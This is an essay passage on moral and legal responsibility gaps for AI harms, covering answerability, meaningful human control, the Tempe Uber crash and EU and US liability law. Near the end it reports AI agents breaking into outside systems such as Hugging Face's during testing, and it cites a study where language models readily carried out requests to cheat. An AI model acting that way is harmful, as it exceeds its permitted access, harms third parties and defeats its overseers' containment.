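In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), the philosopher Maximilian Kiener defends "strict moral answerability", which applies to anyone who caused or contributed to a harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. It is strict because it does not require fault. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but he would wrong the parents a second time if he dismissed the death as nothing to do with him. They may ask him what happened and whether he took care,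 and he owes them a reply, even if he can only say that he did his best and failed.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that a reason still applies after we fail to act on it. A parent who promised to take the children to the beach today but cannot ought to take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Likewise, a driver who tried to protect pedestrians but killed one ought to do the next best thing, which includes answering for the death.

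In the case of AI, this makes a great many people responsible. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. Neither choice alone would have caused a crash, but together they cause one on a foggy day. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and in a real case so are testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants. Kiener calls this "abundance". It creates its own problem, because the victims cannot practically demand answers from everyone, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust.

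Whether this fills Matthias's gap depends on which part of the gap is meant. Matthias thought a person needs control both to owe an explanation and to deserve blame. The lorry driver is a good counterexample to the first claim, since he lacked control over the death and still owes the parents an answer. As for the second, Kiener and Matthias agree that the driver is not to blame. Kiener replies that once people have a fair and workable way of answering to one another, defenders of the gap must explain why anyone would still need blame. He still allows blame where the answers reveal a fault. His reasons for shifting the question from culpability to answerability will not satisfy someone who thinks, as Sparrow does, that a wrongful killing calls for a culprit.

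*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments".

### Volunteering for responsibility

Someone may be able to fill the gap by agreeing to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, proposed a "blank check", by which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for a robot's actions. Kiener asked in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022) whether people could likewise take responsibility for harm that AI has caused, just by saying that they do.

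Lang and colleagues apply this to medicine by dividing responsibility. The hospital and its staff would be responsible for explaining diagnoses to patients and making amends afterwards, and the developers and their companies for anticipating errors and preventing them from recurring. A radiologist would tell the patient that he relied on a tool that rarely errs, that this did her grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed her. The hospital might help with the family's losses, and the company would use the error to retrain the system. All of them chose to build or use the system knowing that it would sometimes fail in ways nobody could explain.

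One objection is that saying "it was my fault" does not make it so. An innocent man who confesses to a crime may go to prison, but he does not become guilty. Kiener's later work gives a partial reply. If the volunteers were already answerable, their declaration gives others permission to hold them to account without singling them out unfairly, rather than creating responsibility from nothing. This works for answerability and compensation, but it cannot make anyone culpable.

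The proposal also depends on people being willing to take responsibility. Lang and colleagues say that those who refuse do something wrong but are not to blame for it. If every company and hospital refused, patients would suffer a second wrong for which nobody was to blame, which would be another responsibility gap.

### Whether a gap would do any harm

The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that any of this effort is necessary. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), he asks people who worry about gaps to say when gaps occur and why they matter. A machine's unpredictability does not excuse anyone who uses it carelessly or means to do harm. So a gap can arise only where everyone took proper care, and Königs finds it unclear which cases those are.

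Königs argues that responsibility gaps would not remove people's reasons to be careful. Careless and malicious people would still deserve blame and punishment, and would still have a moral duty to pay for the damage they cause. He is also not persuaded by Sparrow's claim that killing disrespects the enemy when no one is responsible for it. He suggests that an army could show respect with monuments or a minute's silence, and that the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might require autonomous weapons.

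Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025), replies that a harmless responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. This is partly a dispute about words. Königs defines a gap as a case where nobody is responsible because of a machine's autonomy, and he says that if the definition also required that someone ought to be responsible, he would deny that gaps exist. Champagne also argues that the makers of a truly autonomous robot have no causal link to what it does, so they are not to blame even if they were careless. That may be true of a robot with something like free will, but not of Matthias's lift, whose maker chose its objective and what it would learn from.

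Danaher goes further than Königs and argues that some gaps are welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, in which meeting one moral demand means failing another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will wrong someone, or feel that she has, whatever she does. People may pretend that such a choice is easy, make it themselves and live with the guilt, or pass it to somebody else. Passing it on usually moves the burden to another person, as when social media companies hire moderators to look at horrifying material so that others don't have to. A machine that allocates ventilators would feel no distress, but Danaher argues that we get this benefit only if we do not then trace responsibility back to the people who handed over the choice.

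Ezio Di Nucci holds that people who delegate a decision to a machine keep all their responsibility for it. If hospital managers would be responsible for dividing a budget themselves, they are equally responsible when they have a machine divide it. Danaher answers that handing over a choice can be blameless even when making the choice could not be, much as two farmers may sensibly ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. He also thinks it is often unfair to blame anyone for the outcome of a tragic choice. He would allow delegation only after open discussion and only to reliable systems, and he suggests that social insurance could compensate people for unexpected harm.

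Danaher's argument covers few of the cases that started the debate. No tragic choice is involved when a lift strands an executive or a system misses a tumour. Where the argument does apply, it carries a risk. Danaher says we might sometimes prefer an opaque system because it hides how it weighs one value against another. But a patient denied a ventilator by such a system cannot tell whether the decision was close or the system was biased against her.

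Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that the more people can legitimately avoid blame, the less reason they have to prevent harm. This worry is harder to dismiss than Königs allows. His reply concerns the penalties people deserve, and he explicitly sets aside the penalties they actually face, which affect their behavior a good deal.

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis and colleagues (2025) tested how people behave when a machine can cheat for them. Participants earned more money by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others had a machine report for them. About three-quarters of these participants stayed honest when they had to write explicit rules for the machine, but fewer than one in five did when they only had to set a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. In further experiments,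 participants gave written instructions to language models or to other people, and the models were far more likely than the people to carry out a request to cheat outright.

None of this cheating involved a responsibility gap. Someone who tells a machine to put profit ahead of accuracy knows roughly what will follow and wants it, so Königs would rightly call her culpable. The researchers also did not compare people who could be held responsible with people who could not, so the results do not show that a true gap makes anyone careless. They do show that people behave worse when they can get a dishonest result without explicitly asking for it. A vague goal also leaves less evidence of intent than a written rule to lie, so a culpable person has a better chance of escaping blame.

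## Attempts to close the gap by design and by law

A harm that has no culprit needs a different remedy from one whose culprit escapes blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the phrase "responsibility gap" conflates several problems like these, and they divide the gap into four.

The first is a gap in culpability, or deserving blame. AI makes outcomes harder to predict and increases the number of people who contribute to them. One crash may involve a driver, a carmaker, two software firms, a standards agency and all the other drivers whose data the car learned from. Each may have a good excuse, even if the crash was avoidable.

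A gap in moral accountability arises when people cannot explain their decisions to others, often because they relied on an opaque system. The doctor who cannot tell her patient the reasons for a diagnosis is in this position. Her obligation to the patient is close to answerability.

Public accountability is the duty of officials to explain and justify their actions to the public. Case officers used to have wide discretion over citizens' cases. Automation shifts that discretion to programmers and data analysts, many of them at private firms, whose work the public rarely sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality* (2018), which describes contractors who could not or would not say why their software had made mistakes in the welfare systems of some American states.

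Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to prevent harm and promote goals that society shares. The gap arises when people who build or use AI are unaware of this duty or unable to fulfil it. For example, a manager may sincerely believe that her product benefits the public and that its effect on privacy is not her concern. Soldiers may know the laws of war but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or the strength to resist pressure from their superiors.

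Matthias's argument supports only the first of these gaps. That nobody could predict or prevent what the machine did is an excuse from blame, but a lift company can still explain why it sold a lift that learns. A gap can also arise without a learning machine, since large bureaucracies and corporations have long done harm for which no individual was to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use this division to criticise three common reactions. "Fatalists" such as Matthias and Sparrow treat the culpability gap as new and impossible to solve. "Deflationists" such as Simpson and Müller think it is neither new nor a problem, provided the risk of failure is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this leaves engineers to decide what level of risk is acceptable. They point out that courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions to define medical negligence,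 partly because those opinions can favour the profession. The objection is a little unfair to Simpson and Müller, who give governments the duty to regulate, though regulators often depend on engineers for their figures. "Solutionists" expect a single tool, such as explainable AI or a new liability rule, to solve the whole problem.

### Meaningful human control

Their own remedy is meaningful human control, a phrase from the debate over autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven published in 2018. It is a design standard with two conditions, and it applies to a machine together with the people and institutions around it.

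Under the tracking condition, this whole arrangement must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The machine does not need to contain any values, because the people can supply them. A self-driving car may meet the condition with nobody supervising it, if it keeps to a dedicated lane with signs it can read. Matthias's lift could probably meet it too, if the designer added a rule that nobody may wait longer than five minutes. The lift could then keep learning within a limit that reflects what passengers want.

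The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system to meet two requirements for each relevant action. She must know enough about what the system can and cannot do. She must also understand that others may fairly hold her to account for it, and be able to live up to that role. The condition is meant to prevent scapegoating, where people are blamed for what they had no fair chance to avoid, and avoidable accidents for which nobody is to blame because the necessary abilities belong to different people. For example, a company's managers may have the technical knowledge to prevent crashes but not the motivation, while its drivers have the motivation but not the skill.

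### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the crash as an illustration. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), sets out what each party controlled, which makes a closer test possible.

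Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the crash and looked up about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show, although her lawyers later said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a different phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had trained Vasquez and had forbidden its drivers to use phones, so she seems to meet both the control and knowledge conditions.

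Uber controlled much more. It had deactivated the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests and designed its software not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. The previous autumn, it had replaced crews of two with a single driver, which let it run more cars. It had cameras pointed at the drivers but rarely checked the recordings, even though it had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. Uber also used motorised dummies to train its drivers to expect people crossing away from crosswalks, but it didn't change its software to account for this possibility until after the crash.

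Arizona could have blocked the tests, but it let companies test without applying for permission, so no official had to examine how Uber planned to deal with inattentive drivers.

People could have made these choices differently, and few of the choices had anything to do with machine learning. The Tempe crash was therefore not a responsibility gap in Matthias's sense. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Uber and the Arizona authorities were both, at first sight, partly culpable. Uber chose to test unsafe technology on public roads to speed up its development, and the state wanted to attract technology companies. Both therefore owed Herzberg's family and the public an explanation.

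Only Vasquez faced prosecution. The Yavapai County Attorney's Office (2019) took over the decision about charges because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. It found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" and, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted, did not explain why. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023), she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone, and the prosecutor answered that she had "one job and one job only".

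Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system, and this protects the technology and its makers.

The description fits Vasquez only in part. She could probably have saved Herzberg by watching the road, so it was not a mistake to blame her. But the NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works, and Uber had done little to counter it. If the outcome was unjust, it was because prosecutors charged nobody else.

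On paper, Uber's arrangement might have passed the tracing condition, since it included a trained driver who knew the software's limits and whose job was to compensate for them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would say that it failed, because nobody had properly studied whether drivers could stay alert in that job or trained them to do it. This reading is sensible, but the result depends heavily on how "sufficient" is interpreted, and a company that interprets it loosely can meet the condition by appointing someone to take the blame.

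### Tracing responsibility for systems no one understands

When a network reads only one kind of scan, a person may learn enough about its limits from testing to be culpable for misusing it, even if its workings stay opaque. Moral accountability requires more. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a doctor who answers to her patients should remain able to understand how her AI system functions, and an opaque network may not allow this. By their standard, a hospital that uses such a network may close the culpability gap but leave the accountability gap open, unless the doctor can justify the diagnosis on other grounds.

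Even a developer's culpability is hard to judge when an agent takes on whatever task a customer gives it, because nobody knows the agent's limits well. If being aware of this ignorance counts as sufficient knowledge, the tracing condition is easy to meet, and a developer who releases the agent without good reason is reckless. If sufficient knowledge instead requires more than this, few such agents would meet the condition.

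Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept a similar limit on tracking. They doubt that people can have meaningful human control over machines that reprogram themselves in unpredictable ways, or over machines in places they cannot interpret, such as present-day battlefields. Their theory sets out the conditions under which someone can fairly be held responsible, but it cannot ensure that those conditions are met. When they are not, the remedy is to restrict the system or not use it, an option Matthias called unrealistic.

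### Liability without fault in Europe

The law can decide who pays without deciding who is to blame. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for defective products. It replaces rules from 1985. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026.

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024, final text before signature) counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside any business. According to its preamble, courts should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer, even if customers only use the system online. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they do not have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that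 people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Several of these rules remove excuses that Matthias accepted. Courts must consider a product's ability to go on learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if it came from software that they still control. This would defeat the rover programmer's defence for most products that a company can still update. Warnings in the manual do not make a defective product safe, and companies cannot disclaim liability in their licence terms, a practice of software firms that Nissenbaum complained about. If several firms are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the firms must settle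 the problem of many hands among themselves.

Other rules deal with opacity. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while taking steps to protect its trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. If the case is still excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, the claimant has to show only that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the damage. The court then presumes the defect or the causal link unless the manufacturer rebuts it. In a case about AI, claimants do not have to explain how the system works, or even why its workings make their case hard to prove.

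The directive gives rights to individuals, not companies, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. It does not cover purely financial loss, breaches of privacy or discrimination, although other laws may. A child injured by the galloping AIBO might therefore have a good claim, but the executive who missed his meeting would not, nor would April, whom a biased hiring system rejected. A patient whose tumour the lung cancer system missed would first have to show that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

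One defence makes Matthias's argument relevant again. Manufacturers are not liable if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available. A firm therefore cannot plead its own ignorance, and member states may exclude the defence for some products. But it is unclear how courts will apply it to a network that nobody can interpret. They could reject the defence because the developer knew its product might behave unexpectedly, or accept it because no one could have found the particular flaw. The preamble's remark about unexpected behaviour supports rejecting it.

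In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win claims that do depend on fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in the European Parliament over whether to bring it back. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, said the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, already provides a full rulebook. That Act regulates how companies develop, sell and use AI, but does not itself entitle victims to compensation.

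### American law and the agents that broke out

California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Its text, in AGORA's *California AB 316* (2025), bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The law thus rules out an excuse like the one Sparrow gave the officer, that the machine made its own choice, but still allows Matthias's excuse that nobody could have predicted what the machine would do.

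Foreseeability matters in the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026, in which AI agents broke into outside computer systems during testing. The victims included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the main American hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said that some things agents might do would be criminal if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". In December, *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) also found important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

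Weil's point is about the law. The companies may still be to blame, depending on how carefully they contained their agents. Developers test an agent partly because they do not yet know what it can do, so they have reason to expect surprises. Now that these break-ins are public, no developer can claim to have had no warning that one might happen.

Hugging Face could not claim compensation under the new European directive, because the directive does not give companies a claim. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers the testing and development of AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

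A bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Liability would still depend on fault, so a developer that had set reasonable limits would not be liable under the bill if an agent broke out anyway. A draft proposal by Representative Lori Trahan would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Only Trahan's proposal would cover the case that concerned Matthias, in which everyone was careful and the machine still did harm. The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules, but Weil thinks existing law may leave no one liable.

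### What compensation leaves unsettled

Even if the law compensated every victim, it would not establish who was to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that a rich company can afford to pay, and that liability does not cover risky conduct that happens to hurt no one.

Compensation may not produce an explanation either. Under the European presumptions, a family can win because the system is too complex for them to prove what went wrong. The disclosure rules may produce useful documents, but the court can award damages without anyone finding out why the system failed. After the Tempe crash, the detailed public explanation came from the NTSB, which does not assign blame and whose reports cannot be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.
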